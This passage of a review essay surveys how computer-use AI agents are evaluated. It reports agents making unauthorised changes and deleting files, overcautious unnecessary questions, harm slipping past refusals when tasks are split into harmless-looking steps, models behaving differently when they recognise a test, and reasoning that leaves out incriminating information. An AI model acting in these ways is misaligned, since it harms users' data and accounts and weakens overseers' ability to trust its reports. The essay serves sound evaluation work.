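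Ten runs in each of 30 workspaces are not 300 independent runs, because an agent that overlooks the renewal date once will probably overlook it again in the same workspace. In simulations by D'Oro and colleagues, 95% confidence intervals that allowed only for variation between repeated runs contained the true success rate just 17% of the time. Also allowing for variation between starting configurations raised this to 56%, and adding variation between tasks raised it to 95%. To allow for all three, they draw tasks at random with replacement, then configurations within each task, then runs within each configuration. They repeat this 1,000 times and use the middle 95% of the resulting scores as the interval.

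Repeated runs matter because one missed check can cause harm. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) ran an agent based on GPT-5 ten times on each OSWorld task. The agent solved about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% every time. If runs are independent, an agent that makes a necessary check in 95% of them has only about a 60% chance of making it in all ten.

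To compare two agents or two sets of instructions, the same researchers run both on the same tasks and count the tasks whose reliability changes. If a new instruction makes *b* tasks reliable and *c* tasks unreliable, McNemar's test statistic is (*b* − *c*)²/(*b* + *c*). With 12 improvements and 3 setbacks, the statistic is 5.4, above the usual threshold of 3.84, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

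### Changes the user didn't request

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABench, a set of 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task comes with a list of the changes the user has authorised. A program replays the agent's actions and flags any change that isn't on the list, apart from trivial ones such as marking an answered email as read.

Eleven models attempted every task once, and 15.2% of the 2,211 runs included an unauthorised change. In about half of those runs, people outside the workspace could see the change. When asked to reply to a client's complaint, four models sent the reply but also commented on a linked support ticket. A test that checked only for the reply would miss that comment.

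In 45 tasks, the agent received an ambiguous request, such as to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email when she had sent two with that subject. The models had instructions to ask in such cases, but in 38.8% of runs on these tasks they changed something first. The benchmark counts every ambiguous task as successful whatever the agent does, which inflates the headline finding that 12.8% of successful runs included an unauthorised change. On the other 156 tasks, the figure was 4.1%.

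Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest share of runs with unauthorised changes, at 5.5%, and Qwen 3.5 Plus the highest, at 25.9%. Gemini also stopped to ask unnecessary questions most often, on 17.3% of the unambiguous tasks, so part of its good result probably comes from general caution. In a further test on 115 tasks, three models were told to ask before contacting outsiders or changing anything the user hadn't named. This cut the share of runs with unauthorised changes by 52% to 71% but lowered the completion rate by 13 to 17 percentage points. Some of that drop may be because nobody in the test answered the agents' questions.

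What counts as authorised is partly a matter of opinion. Three people reviewed 106 of the changes and reached no clear majority on 28 of them. On the other 78, the majority agreed with the program 72 times.

A careful reader can see the harm in SABench from the prompt, which gave every model the full contents of the mailbox, calendar and ticket system, including both of Alice's emails. The benchmark tests whether an agent stays within the request, but the agent never has to look for facts that aren't in its prompt.

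*CAREFUL-BENCH* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) adds a simulated user who answers questions to the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a widely used test in which models call functions of simulated services. In the original test, the simulated user follows a fixed script and never answers, so a model fails if it asks before deleting something. The original scores longer conversations mainly on the final state of the services, so extra calls usually don't lower the score.

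The researchers ran each of the 128 functions and compared the service's state before and after. Forty-nine functions changed the state. Two people and two Claude models then judged which of these were destructive, for example because they deleted data, contacted other people or moved money. The final list has 24 functions, each judged destructive by at least one of the four annotators.

Kovalenko and Redchych then rescored the models' conversations, failing any that included an unrequested destructive call or a duplicate write. On the basic set of 200 conversations, Llama-xLAM-2-8B, a small open model, fell from 77.0% to 62.5%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 fell only from 71.5% to 69.0% and overtook it.

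Claude Haiku 5.5's average score under the leaderboard's own rules rose from 49.1% to 53.5% with a user who answered, mainly because of questions that clarified the request. Models very rarely asked for permission. No model completed more than six of the 712 conversations that required a destructive call with every such call confirmed. The user had already asked for those actions, and few people want an assistant to ask again about a file they have just told it to delete. This figure alone therefore doesn't show carelessness, and the calls that the user hadn't requested are better evidence of it.

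No function description in CAREFUL-Bench mentions that a call deletes, sends or pays, but names such as "delete_message" and "book_flight" largely reveal these effects. Adding labels for read-only and destructive functions made no measurable difference to any of the eight models tested with them. The labels may have been redundant, or the models may not have used them. Either way, developers can't count on a label alone to make an agent careful.

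### Pursuing a goal without examining its context

An agent can also cause harm by doing exactly what the user asked. *Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2026) introduces BLIND-ACT, a set of 90 desktop tasks in which a sensible assistant would stop or look more closely. Some requests contradict themselves, such as turning off the firewall to make a computer more secure. In another task, the user asks the agent to run a script that tidies a folder, but the folder contains two scripts. Agents often picked one by its name without opening it, and deleted all the files. Other tasks contain preset permissions or subscriptions that agents overlook, much like those in the shared workspace.

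Across nine models, most from 2025, agents set out to take the harmful course in 80.8% of tasks on average and carried it out in 41.3%. Prompting them to pause and reflect before each step lowered the first figure to 61.4%. The researchers had refined the tasks until they reliably produced this behaviour, so the percentages don't show how common it is in ordinary work. A careful reader could see most of the harm in the request, on the screen or in a file the agent had to read anyway. The two scripts are closer to hidden state, because the agent had to open them to learn what they did.

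*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on OS-Blind, which has 300 tasks with harmless-sounding instructions. For example, the agent may have to log in to a site that is really a phishing page, or forward a document that contains passwords. A task counts as harmful if the agent does harm in any of three attempts, which happened on 73.0% of tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 48.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. Opus did harm in all three attempts on 89 tasks, or about 30%, so the rate depends heavily on whether one harmful attempt is enough to count.

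When GPT-5 divided the work into small steps and passed them to Sonnet, the harmful share rose from 73.0% to 92.7%. A step such as "type the username" looks harmless when its purpose is hidden. When the two Claude models worked alone, almost all their refusals came at the first step. This is worrying for consequential clicks, because the decisive fact may appear only after the agent has opened several pages.

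Ding and colleagues' examples show three kinds of failure. Both Claude models failed to look for evidence in tasks with malicious setup scripts. They ran the scripts without opening them first because they trusted the project's instructions. Sonnet misread the evidence when it mistook fake pop-ups for genuine system messages, though Opus often recognised the fakes. Opus failed to change its decision when it correctly identified a gambling site but still wrote a strategy guide for it.

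In all these examples, a careful reader could have found the harm on the screen or in a file that was easy to open. The problem on the trial page is more like those in World of Workflows, which has unseen automatic rules, and RetryBench, where one timeout can have several causes.

### Results on current models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company tested its new model, Astra. It reports that Astra is significantly less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to take potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and office settings. These include unauthorised transactions, data loss and excessive access. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour.

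Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Mythos 5, the predecessor of Mythos 5.1, still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions. These broad measures indicate whether a model does less damage than an earlier one, but not whether it checks better. An agent could also improve on them by declining more often. OpenAI cautions that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable.

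Agents may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's internal activity appears largely to distinguish tests from real use, although the effect on its behaviour has been modest so far. A workspace with three employees and a well-known test card number would be easy to recognise as a test. If an agent checks more carefully there, the test will underestimate the harm it does in real workspaces. Testers could run the same task with and without such clues and compare how often the agent checks, though they can't be sure they have removed every clue.

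### What the agent's reasoning can show

An agent's written reasoning can suggest why it checked something. If an agent writes that it needs the renewal date and then opens the billing settings, it was probably looking for that date. But the reasoning doesn't always match the action. In one BLIND-ACT task, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote that a requested permission setting was insecure and recommended a safer one, then applied the insecure setting.

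An agent's reasoning may also leave things out. OpenAI found that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information there. Reasoning that contains nothing suspicious therefore doesn't prove that the agent checked for the right reason.

The matched workspaces provide stronger evidence because the two in each pair look identical to the agent until it opens the billing settings. If, over many pairs, it then starts the trials that lapse but not those that renew, the result of the check must be affecting its decision. If it opens the settings every time and then starts every trial, the check isn't affecting its decision, whatever the agent writes in its reasoning.

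### Recordings, copies and live services

Tests that use recorded replies are easy to repeat, but they can penalise good checks. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026) uses recordings to rank agents that work through the Model Context Protocol. An agent can take steps in a different order, but a call with no counterpart in the recording returns an error. An agent could therefore fail for opening a useful help page that the recorded agent never opened. The benchmark's live mode allows any sequence of calls, but the result then depends on when the test runs.

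A working copy of the scheduling tool would let an agent take any route without charging real cards. But it would contain only the side effects its developers thought to include. If they didn't know about the hold on the card, no agent could fail the test by overlooking it. Testers can look for missing side effects by running a few trials on the live service with their own accounts and cards. They can then wait past the renewal date and compare the bills, emails and access lists with what the copy produced. A few live runs can't measure a rare harm, but each unexpected charge or email is a side effect the developers can add to the copy.
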